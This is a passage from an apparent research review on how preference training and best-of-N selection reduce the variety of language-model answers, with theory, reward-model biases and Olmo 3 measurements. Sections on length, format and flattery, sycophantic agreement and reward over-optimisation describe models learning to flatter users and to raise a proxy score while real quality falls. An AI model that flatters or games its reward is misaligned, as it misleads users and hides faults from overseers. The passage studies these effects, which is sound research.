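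All of this describes a model that imitates the selected answers. Ferbach and colleagues use no rejected answers, so their theorems don't cover DPO, which with hard labels has no finite stopping point even in a single round. The result of repeated penalised training also depends on the reference model. If the developer replaces the reference with the newest model after every round, t rounds at penalty β have the same optimum as one round at β/t, so ten rounds at 0.1 would take C to 52.9%. If the developer keeps the original reference, C's optimum stays at 22.7% however many rounds follow.

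### Mixing the original data back in

Ferbach and colleagues also studied loops in which every training set includes a fixed share of reference data, either real data or samples from the initial model. If that share is g, each answer keeps at least g times its reference probability, regardless of the selection. If half the data comes from the initial model, A's probability therefore cannot fall below 25%. Under hard picks it settles almost exactly there, because A is rarely picked from a pool and nearly all of its probability comes from the reference data.

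In such a loop, the average of exp(r), where r is the reward, provably stays above its original level. The KL divergence from the reference distribution also has a proven upper bound, but only if the picked samples make up less than 1/N of the training data, where N is the pool size. For pools of eight, that share must be below 12.5%, and at 10% the bound is 1.50 nats. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a larger share doesn't imply collapse.

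Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500 by soft picks. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the model collapsed towards airplanes within ten rounds, as the theory predicts. A second experiment is more informative about accidental bias, because its reward was the classifier's confidence in the most likely class, whichever that was, so no class was favoured by design. The classes still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some than others. When two-thirds of the training data were real images, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

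The reference share has to be renewed in every round. Qiao and colleagues analysed a loop that keeps the original data and adds each round's samples to it. Without selection, and with 200 samples per round from a bell curve, the expected variance settles at about 99% of its original value. When the loop adds only the samples closest to a fixed target, the variance falls to zero, even though all the earlier data are kept. It falls as a power of the number of rounds, which is slower than when each round replaces the old data. This happens because the original data become a smaller share of the total each round. In the A, B, C example with hard picks, they would make up a tenth of the total after nine rounds, leaving A at about 5%, and a hundredth after 99 rounds, leaving A at 0.5%.

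The paper examines evaluators with a narrow view, such as a hospital that checks synthetic patient records against its own patients. The hospital discards records of patients unlike its own because they look wrong, so a check intended to protect quality removes the rare cases. The paper lists best-of-N sampling among the selection methods its analysis covers. But the proof assumes bell-shaped data and a score with a single nearby peak, so it doesn't show what happens when several different answers are equally good.

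### When the evaluator changes too

In the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues, the same model writes and grades the answers, so every round of training also changes the grader. Theorems that assume a fixed reward therefore can't be used to determine where the loop ends. The closest theory concerns human users whose taste shifts towards what they see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) represent each output as a vector of features and the users' taste as another vector. The reward is how well the two match. After each round, the taste vector moves a set fraction of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

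With no reference data, any output is a possible end state, in which the model produces only that output and the users' taste matches it exactly. The loop provably converges to a particular output if both the model and the users' taste start close enough to it and no other output has identical features. Because the users' taste drifts, the starting point can determine which output survives, whereas a fixed evaluator always leads the loop to the answers it scores highest. The surviving output then receives the highest possible reward, partly because the users have adapted to it, so a developer who monitored only the scores would conclude that the training had worked.

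The main experiment doesn't isolate this effect. On CIFAR-10, a taste that initially favoured only airplanes raised their share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and one that initially favoured only cats did the same for cats. Each taste started entirely on the winning class and moved only 1% of the way per round, so a fixed evaluator would have produced much the same result.

Reference data helped here as well. With 90% real images, the classes stayed close to equal from both starting points. The theorem that guarantees a unique end state can't explain this, because at the experiment's settings it applies only if less than one image in ten billion is synthetic. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are worst-case. They also gave four classes extra weight in the reference data to protect them. All four stayed above the 8% target with 67% synthetic data. With equal weights,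 they were between 5.9% and 7.7% even though only 50% of the data was synthetic.

It is unclear how far this applies to a model that grades its own answers. The model might start to rate its own habits more highly, as the users do in this theory, or training might improve its judgement. In either case, once hard selection has made an answer too rare to appear in any pool, a better evaluator in a later round cannot pick it.

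### Evaluators with different or hostile preferences

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. Let r be the genuine users' reward, s the reward that the hostile pickers follow, and φ their share of the picks. For large pools, their update implies that the average of exp(r) changes in one round by

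$$(1-\varphi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} + \varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[e^{r},e^{s}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{s}]}$$

If the covariance is zero or positive, genuine reward still rises, although more slowly when the hostile picks are unrelated to quality. If the covariance is negative, genuine reward can fall. If the hostile scores are the exact reverse of the genuine ones and all the gaps are small, the hostile pickers must make half of the picks to stop genuine reward from rising. If their scores are nine times as spread out, they need only about a tenth of the picks. The same formula applies to an honest evaluator that makes mistakes, where s is the mistaken reward.

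They also find that adding real data is not a sufficient defence, because their guarantee of improvement over the real data disappears when the covariance is negative. Losing that guarantee does not prove harm, and a fixed share of real data still limits how far the model can move.

Honest disagreement between those who select the outputs can also remove variety. In *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025), a model's owner selects first and the public second. If the two share some favourite outputs, only the shared ones survive. If they share none, the paper concludes that the owner decides which outputs remain and the public chooses among those. It also proves that when their favourites differ, no selection process of this kind can simultaneously keep both parties' separate favourites, give the parties equal influence and avoid depending on the initial model.

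The evidence for the owner's advantage is weak. If one soft pick from a large pool followed another, the two would multiply an output's probability by the exponential of the summed rewards whatever their order, so going first would give no advantage. The advantage must therefore come from something else, such as the model training directly on the owner's picks. In a test with GPT-2, a small language model, the two parties wanted different lengths and the output settled at around four words. The main text gives the owner's target as one to three words, but a figure caption gives three to four, so the result supports an owner's advantage only if the caption is right.

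*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful result. In its model, each pick follows one of two preferences at random, the first with probability q. If the two preferences favour clearly different outputs, and outputs that suit neither become less common, both favoured groups survive. The first group's share approaches q as the preferences move further apart. The gap in scores has to be large. If each preference scores the other's favourites three points below its own, using each preference half the time leaves each group with a share between 47% and 53%. With a gap of 0.02, as between A and C, the bounds allow any split, including total collapse.

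On CIFAR-10, when selection alternated equally between two preferences, the final entropy over the ten classes was 1.10 nats, compared with 0.03 under a single preference. With five equally frequent preferences it was 1.69, out of a maximum of 2.30. But when one of two preferences governed only 30% of the picks, entropy fell to 0.04. A 30–70 split between two classes would have given 0.61, so the less frequent preference had almost no effect on which classes survived.

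## How do the evaluator's blind spots shape which answers survive?

The calculations so far took the evaluator's scores as given. But a score mixes what the evaluator is meant to measure with other things, and top-score selection responds to the total. Suppose the scores in a pool and some trait of the answers, such as their length, jointly follow a bell curve with correlation ρ. The expected value of that trait in the winning answer is then

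$$\rho \, m_N$$

standard deviations above the average answer. Here m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve: 1.16 for N = 5, 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.51 for N = 100. The lowest-scored answer is equally far below the average, so the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer is twice as large. The evaluator need not measure the trait for this to happen, because any correlation is enough.

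### Random error

Suppose an evaluator's score is the sum of an answer's quality and an unrelated error, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Quality and error then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the score. The highest-scoring answer in a pool of ten has an expected quality of 1.09 and an expected error of the same size. In a pool of 100, both rise to 1.77. Error therefore accounts for half of the winner's expected lead over the average score, but a larger pool still yields better answers on average. An evaluator without error would choose answers with an expected quality of 1.54 from a pool of ten and 2.51 from a pool of 100.

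The split is even because quality and error have the same spread. If the answers in a pool are nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation of only 0.2, the winner of ten has an expected quality of 0.06 and an expected error of 1.51. Selection then mostly finds the answer the evaluator overrates most.

Random error slows the narrowing of the kinds of answer but doesn't cause it, as with the scatter of scores within each kind in the earlier examples. Averaging three independent grades, as Yuan and colleagues did, would raise the winner's expected quality in a pool of ten from 1.09 to 1.33. Averaging helps only if the error changes from one grading to the next, and a reward model's error normally stays the same.

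These results depend on the bell curve, under which very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that the evaluator scores 99 answers in 100 correctly and adds 10 points to the other one, whatever its quality. The winner's expected quality is 1.39 in a pool of ten, 1.09 in a pool of 100 and 0.83 in a pool of 200, because larger pools are more likely to contain an overrated answer. Still larger pools would usually contain several overrated answers, and since each gets the same bonus, the best of them would win. But if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, the largest errors keep growing with the pool. If quality has lighter tails than the error, the winner's expected quality then falls back toward that of an average answer as the pool grows.

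*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a matching result for training with a KL penalty. If the reward's error is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and being no more useful than it. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty leads to better answers. The paper also measures the tails of existing reward models and finds them consistent with light-tailed error, so the catastrophic case is possible but doesn't describe current practice.

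An error that affects one answer in 100 appears in only 4.9% of pools of five answers, but over 60,000 prompts that amounts to about 2,900 pairs. The model learns little from these pairs if the overrated answers have nothing in common, but if they share a stock phrase, every pair trains the model to use it.

### A preference for typical text

One such pattern may come from the people whose comparisons train the reward model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute mode collapse partly to typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar, probable text even when quality is equal. They base the hypothesis on findings in psychology, including that people come to like what they have often seen and judge easily processed statements to be truer. Their model of the reward is

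$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

The first term is the answer's real usefulness. The second is its log-probability under a base model, a proxy for how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison between two answers to the same prompt.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper takes 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tests whether the answer more probable under a base model received the higher helpfulness rating. It reports α = 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. Both estimates are well above zero, the value that would mean no bias (p < 10⁻¹⁴).

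The step from this bias to collapse is short. Substituting the biased reward into the optimum of the KL-penalised objective gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When answers have equal real usefulness, the exponential is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on the reference distribution raised to a power greater than one. This makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer, as lowering the sampling temperature does. The next table applies the formula to A, B and C, now with equal real usefulness and one token each.

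| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Optimum with α = 0.57, β = 1 | 59.3% | 26.6% | 14.1% |
| Optimum with α = 0.57, β = 0.1 | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Winners of pools of eight, any α above 0 | 99.6% | 0.4% | under 0.001% |

Here the answer that survives is A, which the model already preferred, whereas in the earlier version of the example it was C. The outcome depends on the size of α under the penalised objective, but under top-score selection even the slightest preference for typical text decides it if the answers are otherwise equal. To score level with A at α = 0.57, C would need a real advantage of 0.52, which means unbiased raters would prefer C to A in 63% of comparisons.

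The estimate implies a much weaker effect for longer answers. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token. In per-token units, with β = 0.1, the power γ is 6.7 for a one-token answer but only 1.03 for a 200-token answer. If two long answers differ by half a nat per token, raters with this bias would favour the more typical one about 57% of the time. This preference is modest, but it is in the same direction on every prompt.

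It is also uncertain how much of α is bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and predictable text may be easier to follow. Raters would then have good reasons for some of the preference, though the effect on variety would be the same. The HelpSteer comparison is evidence that the preference exists, but it doesn't measure how much of the lost variety in any trained model is due to that preference.

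A more accurate reward model would not remove the typicality bias. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that even a perfectly estimated reward can contain it, because the bias is in the preferences that the reward model is trained to reproduce. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the bias.

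### Answers of similar quality

After some training, the answers in a pool are often all acceptable, so the evaluator has to separate them by small differences. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how well evaluators do this, using 50 open-ended prompts based on real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared the answers in each of ten pairs. This produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons, with far more judgments per answer than the three or so in most preference data.

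They then scored the same answers with six highly ranked reward models and with four judge set-ups, which used GPT-4o and versions of Prometheus, a model built for grading. They also used 56 ordinary language models to derive scores from perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. They compared how well each set of scores correlated with the average human verdict, overall and on two subsets: pairs that many people considered similar in quality, and pairs that people disagreed about.

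The table gives a selection of the pairwise results. Each subset holds 325 of the 500 pairs.

| Evaluator | All pairs | Most similar in quality | Most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Nemotron 70B reward model | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B reward model | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o as judge, overall quality | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
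| Perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Most of the correlations are low even across all pairs. The reward models' correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.40, although all of these models had scored well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. On the pairs of similar quality, the Tulu model's agreement fell by almost half. GPT-4o's agreement fell so little that chance could explain the drop, since a correlation based on 325 pairs has a standard error of about 0.06. On the disputed pairs, GPT-4o's agreement nearly disappeared.

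The perplexity scores matched people's judgments better than five of the six reward models did. On all pairs, their correlations with those judgments ranged from 0.31 to 0.46 across the 56 language models. If a higher score means less surprising text, as it usually does, people on average preferred the more predictable answer, which fits the typicality bias. The result could also mean that the better answers were more fluent.

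Part of the fall in agreement is a statistical effect. Take again an evaluator whose score is the sum of quality and error with equal spread, so that its correlation with quality is 0.71. On answers whose quality varies half as much, the correlation falls to 0.45 even though the evaluator's errors are unchanged. The lower numbers therefore don't show that reward models make larger errors on similar answers. But when a developer selects from a pool of similar answers, errors decide more of the picks, because the differences in quality are smaller.

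Different people may prefer different answers while the average ratings are nearly equal, which suggests that several answers are equally good. Jiang and colleagues stress that if a reward model still gives these answers different scores, the model trained with it learns to overvalue one of them.

The opposite fault is to miss a difference that people care about. An evaluator that doesn't register originality doesn't directly select for or against it, but selection can still remove it through traits the evaluator does register. Suppose original story openings tend to be slightly less polished and the evaluator rewards polish, so that originality has a correlation of −0.2 with the score. By the formula at the start, the winners of pools of ten are then 0.31 standard deviations less original than the average answer and 0.62 less original than the rejected answers, so the model learns to avoid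 originality.

### Is it the evaluator's error if people disagree?

One could defend these evaluators by arguing that a low correlation with individual raters is unavoidable because raters disagree with each other. If one rater loves a poem and another dislikes it, no single score can match both.

This is true of individual raters, which is why each item has 25 verdicts. If two raters' verdicts had a correlation of only 0.05, an evaluator that perfectly predicted the population's average opinion would correlate at 0.22 with any one rater, but at 0.75 with the average of 25. So this much disagreement can't explain why the reward models reached at most 0.40 on the full set of pairs. The reply is stronger for the disputed pairs. If the correlation between raters is just 0.01 there, even the ideal evaluator would reach only 0.45.

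The selection of disputed pairs is also less clean than its name suggests. Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement by

$$1 - \frac{\max(C_1, C_2) + 0.5\,C_{\text{tie}}}{C_{\text{total}}}$$

where C₁ and C₂ count the people who preferred each answer and C_tie counts those who saw no difference. A split of 13 to 12 gives 0.48. A pair that all 25 people call a tie gives 0.50, so unanimous agreement that two answers are equal counts as slightly more disputed than an almost even split. The disputed pairs therefore overlap with those of similar quality, and the results don't separate the effects of the two. The researchers report that other ways of choosing the subsets led to the same conclusions.

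For the 1-to-5 ratings, they instead measured disagreement by the entropy of each answer's 25 ratings, which doesn't have this flaw. On the roughly 120 answers with the highest entropy, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.37, down from 0.43 on all 750, and the Tulu reward model's was 0.32, down from 0.46. These drops are smaller than those for pairs.

Even if an evaluator predicts average ratings perfectly, selecting the top-scored answers can discard the one that half the raters like best. An answer that half the raters score 5 and the other half score 1 has the same average as an answer that everyone scores 3. Both would rank below an answer that everyone scores slightly above 3. The loss comes from using the average as the target.

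Reward models trained on comparisons have a related problem. Skobelev and colleagues cite a result that pooling raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. On average, X earns 1.2 points, Y earns 1.4 and Z earns 0.4. Y wins, although 60% of the raters prefer X. Without Z in the comparisons, X would have won. An answer that some raters rank first and others rank last can therefore lose to a compromise, and the winner can depend on which other answers were in the comparison data.

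### Length, format and flattery

Evaluators also have consistent preferences that their developers did not intend. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five of them: length, structure such as lists, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. They rewrote ordinary answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, so that a preference for the rewritten version could be traced to that feature. The evaluators preferred the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time, and their choices differed from people's in about 40% of cases.

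In the preference data behind such evaluators, the five features had a slightly negative average correlation with human labels (−0.12) but a clearly positive one with a strong reward model's labels (+0.36), so the reward model had not just copied what people liked. Further training on examples that countered these tastes reduced the disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

The formula at the start shows how selection acts on a preference of this kind. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.3 with length, and answer lengths in a pool have a standard deviation of 80 words. In pools of five, the chosen answer is on average 28 words longer than a typical one and 56 words longer than the rejected one. This difference is hard to notice in any single pair. Over tens of thousands of pairs, though, length is one of the most consistent differences between chosen and rejected answers, because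 the merits of a particular story or explanation vary from prompt to prompt. A model trained with DPO is likely to learn early to write longer answers, since doing so can raise the probability of chosen answers across all prompts.

An evaluator's taste for numbered lists or flattery narrows answers differently from a preference for typical text. If the evaluator rates numbered lists highly, the answers can all take on that format and still keep their range of ideas. A measure of wording or templates would detect this loss, but distinct_k might not. Flattery is more likely to affect content, because an answer that agrees with the user on a disputed question leaves out the objections.

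### Reward over-optimisation

When training continues to raise an evaluator's score after the answers have stopped improving, researchers speak of reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the standard account of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. People are too slow and expensive to rate answers at every stage of an experiment, so a large reward model stood in for them. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels and then selected answers with the smaller models, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N, they described the large model's score with the curve

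$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}}$$

where d measures how far selection has moved the distribution from the original model, and a and b are constants that depend on the evaluator. The score peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger reward models and more training data delay the decline.

A single round with a small pool moves the model only a short way along this curve. With the usual formula for the KL divergence, d is 1.10 for pools of eight, and doubling it would take pools of about 335. But three rounds of imitating the best of eight would more than double it, and DPO can move the model further than the selected answers alone would. A recipe that is safe for one round may therefore pass the peak in the third, which can't be detected from the evaluator's scores.

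Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, that best-of-N can get worse as N grows if the reward model is imperfect. They propose a more cautious selection method whose guarantee doesn't weaken as the pool grows. Skobelev and colleagues add that several causes of lost variety in preference training, including typicality bias and pooling different raters, persist however much preference data a developer collects.

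Over-optimisation and loss of variety often occur together, but either can happen alone. Even a faultless evaluator can reduce a model to one excellent answer, and heavy-tailed random error in an evaluator's ratings can make answers worse without changing the proportion of each kind.

### Why the faults become harder to find

Selection also removes the evidence that would expose the evaluator's faults. If an evaluator underrates a good kind of answer, a developer could discover this by asking people to compare that kind with the evaluator's picks, but only if both appear in the same pool. As selection makes the underrated kind rarer, fewer pools contain it. If 20% of the model's answers are of that kind, 83% of pools of eight contain at least one. At 2% the figure is 15%, and at 0.2% it is 1.6%. To find 50 pools with such an answer, the developer would need to check about 60 pools at 20%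 and more than 3,000 at 0.2%.

The same thing happens when the evaluator has a stable preference, such as for flattery. Once every answer flatters the user, flattery adds about the same amount to each score and no longer affects the ranking. Training then stops making the model more flattering, so a check of the pairs would find no difference in flattery between chosen and rejected answers. But no pair contains a plain answer that could shift the model back. If the developer trains a new reward model on people's comparisons of these answers, it will learn nothing about plain ones, and its scores for them will be guesses.

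A second evaluator helps only if it makes different mistakes. Averaging the scores of two judges with errors of equal size halves the error variance if their errors are unrelated, but cuts it by only 10% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. With that correlation, averaging ten judges still leaves 82% of the error variance. Judges from the same model family share much of their training data and post-training, so they are likely to share errors too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. A judge from the same family as the trained model may therefore reward the habits it is supposed to catch, and agreement between several such judges is weak evidence that the answer they rate highest is the best one.

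## How much variety is lost, and is the choice of pairs to blame?

In theory, top-score selection can remove most of a model's variety in one round. Its effect in practice is harder to establish, because a finished model has usually also gone through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and either can narrow its answers too. Early studies compared whole training methods. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF left models less varied than supervised fine-tuning alone did. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras point out in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) that later studies traced the loss to different stages, DPO for stories and supervised fine-tuning for reasoning problems. Those studies used different tasks, so their results can all be right without identifying a general cause.

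### The loss at each stage of training

Karouzos and colleagues studied the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. They tested 13 copies from three lines of training that share a base model. The Think line, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was trained first on supervised data from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then with DPO, and then with reinforcement learning. The Instruct line, which answers directly, went through the same three stages, with supervised data from more sources. The RL-Zero line consists of six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

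The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 on 15 tasks and removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring. Their main measure is the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, where 0 means all the answers are the same. The table gives the average over all tasks and results for four of them: stories, news summaries (XSum), questions on contested values (PRISM) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

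| | All 15 tasks | Stories | News summaries | Contested values | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.323 | 0.540 | 0.451 | 0.408 | 0.172 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.120 | 0.240 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| Think, after DPO | 0.104 | 0.205 | 0.064 | 0.089 | 0.052 |
| Think, final | 0.117 | 0.199 | 0.092 | 0.091 | 0.051 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.190 | 0.276 | 0.282 | 0.141 | 0.105 |
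| Instruct, after DPO | 0.119 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.096 | 0.141 |
| Instruct, final | 0.107 | 0.202 | 0.081 | 0.090 | 0.078 |
| RL-Zero with mathematics rewards | 0.306 | 0.543 | 0.436 | 0.393 | 0.154 |

Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in DPO, then regained 4% in reinforcement learning. For Instruct, Karouzos and colleagues report losses of 38%, 23% and 5% at the same three stages. The 38% is measured against the base model, but Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model that had already lost 62%. The broader data raised average diversity from 0.120 to 0.190, and DPO then lowered it to 0.119. DPO therefore caused the largest drop in Instruct's own training, although most of the gap between Instruct and the base model came from Think's supervised fine-tuning.

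The effect of DPO also depended on the task. It accounted for more than half of the Instruct model's total loss of diversity on news summaries, but only about 15% on stories, where nearly 80% of the loss occurred before any training on preference pairs. On three mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased the Think model's diversity. It did the same for Instruct on GSM8K, though reinforcement learning then reversed the gain.

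The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but some kept much less on particular tasks. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, three of the six kept only about half. The RL-Zero models were also much weaker. They solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and a judge model rated their stories no better than the base model's. Skipping supervised fine-tuning and DPO preserved variety here partly because it left much of the base model's behaviour unchanged.

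For stories, measuring variety by wording gives the opposite result from measuring it by embeddings. The Think model's length-adjusted score for distinct runs of words rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score, which converts embedding similarities into an effective number of different answers, fell for stories from 6.9 out of 16 to about 2.6.

Karouzos and colleagues compared existing models and didn't change the data themselves, so their evidence doesn't establish the abstract's conclusion that "data composition" determines the collapse. Think and Instruct differ in their supervised data, starting point, answer format and preference pairs. Elsewhere in the paper, they say only that data composition "co-varies" with where the loss occurs, and they leave direct tests to future work. Having only two teacher models is a plausible cause of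 Think's early loss. But if the teachers' own preference training had already narrowed them, Think would inherit that narrowness through supervised fine-tuning, and the loss would appear at that stage even though preference training had caused it.

Karouzos and colleagues also suppressed the Think model's written-out reasoning to test whether it makes the answers alike. Without it, diversity on summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose sharply on both sets of news summaries. These results contradict their report that diversity did not recover on any task. However, the summaries became much worse, so some of the added variety probably consists of errors. The changes on the other tasks were much smaller.

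### Where the preference pairs came from

Top-score selection can't explain the small loss of variety during the Think model's DPO stage, because the developers didn't select its pairs by score. The *Olmo 3* team made all 200,000 pairs using the unscored method of *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. The pairs could still have narrowed the model in another way, since a single model wrote every chosen answer and they all share its habits.

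*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes three kinds of pairs among Instruct's roughly 260,000. In 125,000 pairs, the chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 are conversations of several turns, in which a stronger model again wrote the chosen reply. An evaluator therefore picked the answers in just under half of the pairs, and it picked from other models' answers rather than from samples of the model in training. Instruct's large loss of variety during DPO therefore doesn't show whether selecting top-scored answers is to blame.

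Karouzos and colleagues suggest instead that DPO removed more variety from Instruct because Instruct had more to begin with. Training both models on the same pairs could test this, since the models currently differ in both their starting point and their pairs.

Two experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the pairs. The *Olmo 3* team trained one supervised checkpoint on several kinds of preference data and compared average benchmark scores. Taking the lowest-scored answer as the rejected one raised the average from 56.3 to 57.4. Pairing by model size alone gave 57.6, and combining the two sources gave 60.4. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports separate runs on Instruct's two large sets of pairs, measuring how often the model sycophantically agrees with what the user says. The full DPO stage more than doubled that rate,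 and the GPT-judged pairs alone led to a lower rate than the pairs based on model size. Both experiments show that the source of the pairs changes the resulting model, but neither measured variety.

Repeated names in fiction would be a good case for tracing a loss of variety to particular data, because names are easy to count. Suppose a model keeps giving its heroines the same name. With open data such as Olmo 3's, a researcher could count that name in the supervised stories, the chosen answers and the rejected answers, and in new stories from the model after each training stage. If the name is already common after supervised fine-tuning, the preference pairs didn't introduce it. If it first becomes common after DPO, Qwen3 32B may just use it often, which would put it in many chosen answers even if no evaluator preferred it. The researcher would need to replace the name in the suspected data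 and retrain to establish the cause. The same method would work for stock plots, though a classifier would have to recognise them.

### Variety among good answers

Comparing a trained model with its base model overstates the loss of useful variety, because some of the base model's variety comes from bad answers. For example, a base model might write ten different story plots, only three of them coherent, and after training write ten coherent plots of five kinds. Training would have halved the number of different plots but raised the number of different coherent plots from three to five. Shypula and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure diversity that accounts for quality. Karouzos and colleagues report that, on such a measure, preference-tuned models keep more diversity among their high-quality outputs.

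Karouzos and colleagues applied a similar idea to six tasks with checkable answers. They computed the embedding distance first among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. If training had only removed errors, the loss of variety would disappear in the second calculation. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained. On MBPP, another programming set, 38% remained, and on the mathematics tasks 57–64%. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions about their form, 83% remained. Post-training therefore makes correct answers more alike, but on some tasks the loss is much smaller among correct answers than among all answers.

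The remaining loss of variety reduces the benefit of sampling many solutions and taking the most common answer. In one comparison, two models each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. Taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for the model with twice as much diversity among its correct answers, and by 7 points for the other.

This correction can't be applied to stories and contested questions, where variety matters most, because they have no answer key. GPT-4.1-mini, as judge, preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, which suggests that many of the base model's varied stories were poor. For questions on contested values, Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier that detects contradictions between answers. It found that Think's answers still contradicted each other slightly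 more than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. The researchers could not tell whether Think was expressing different viewpoints or was just inconsistent.

### Are language models' answers too alike?

Jiang and colleagues claim more broadly that language models repeat themselves and also resemble one another, an effect they call the Artificial Hivemind. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per prompt from each. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's answers to a prompt exceeded 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. In the best-known example, 25 models responded to a request for a metaphor about time, and their answers appeared to form two groups, one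 about rivers and the other about weavers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026) and objected mainly to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had given the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts as a reference point, which Schaeffer and colleagues measured at about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that, because they share a subject and a vocabulary. They argue that it is fairer to compare answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. In answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them were above 0.8.

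Some excess similarity remained. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. This ratio is rough, because the chart behind the 61.2% appears to count prompts by their average similarity rather than individual pairs. It also doesn't show that the models are unusually alike, since people answering the same prompt would sometimes share an idea too. But the baseline rate for pairs with different ideas comes from models' own answers, so any style the models share raises it and could hide some homogeneity.

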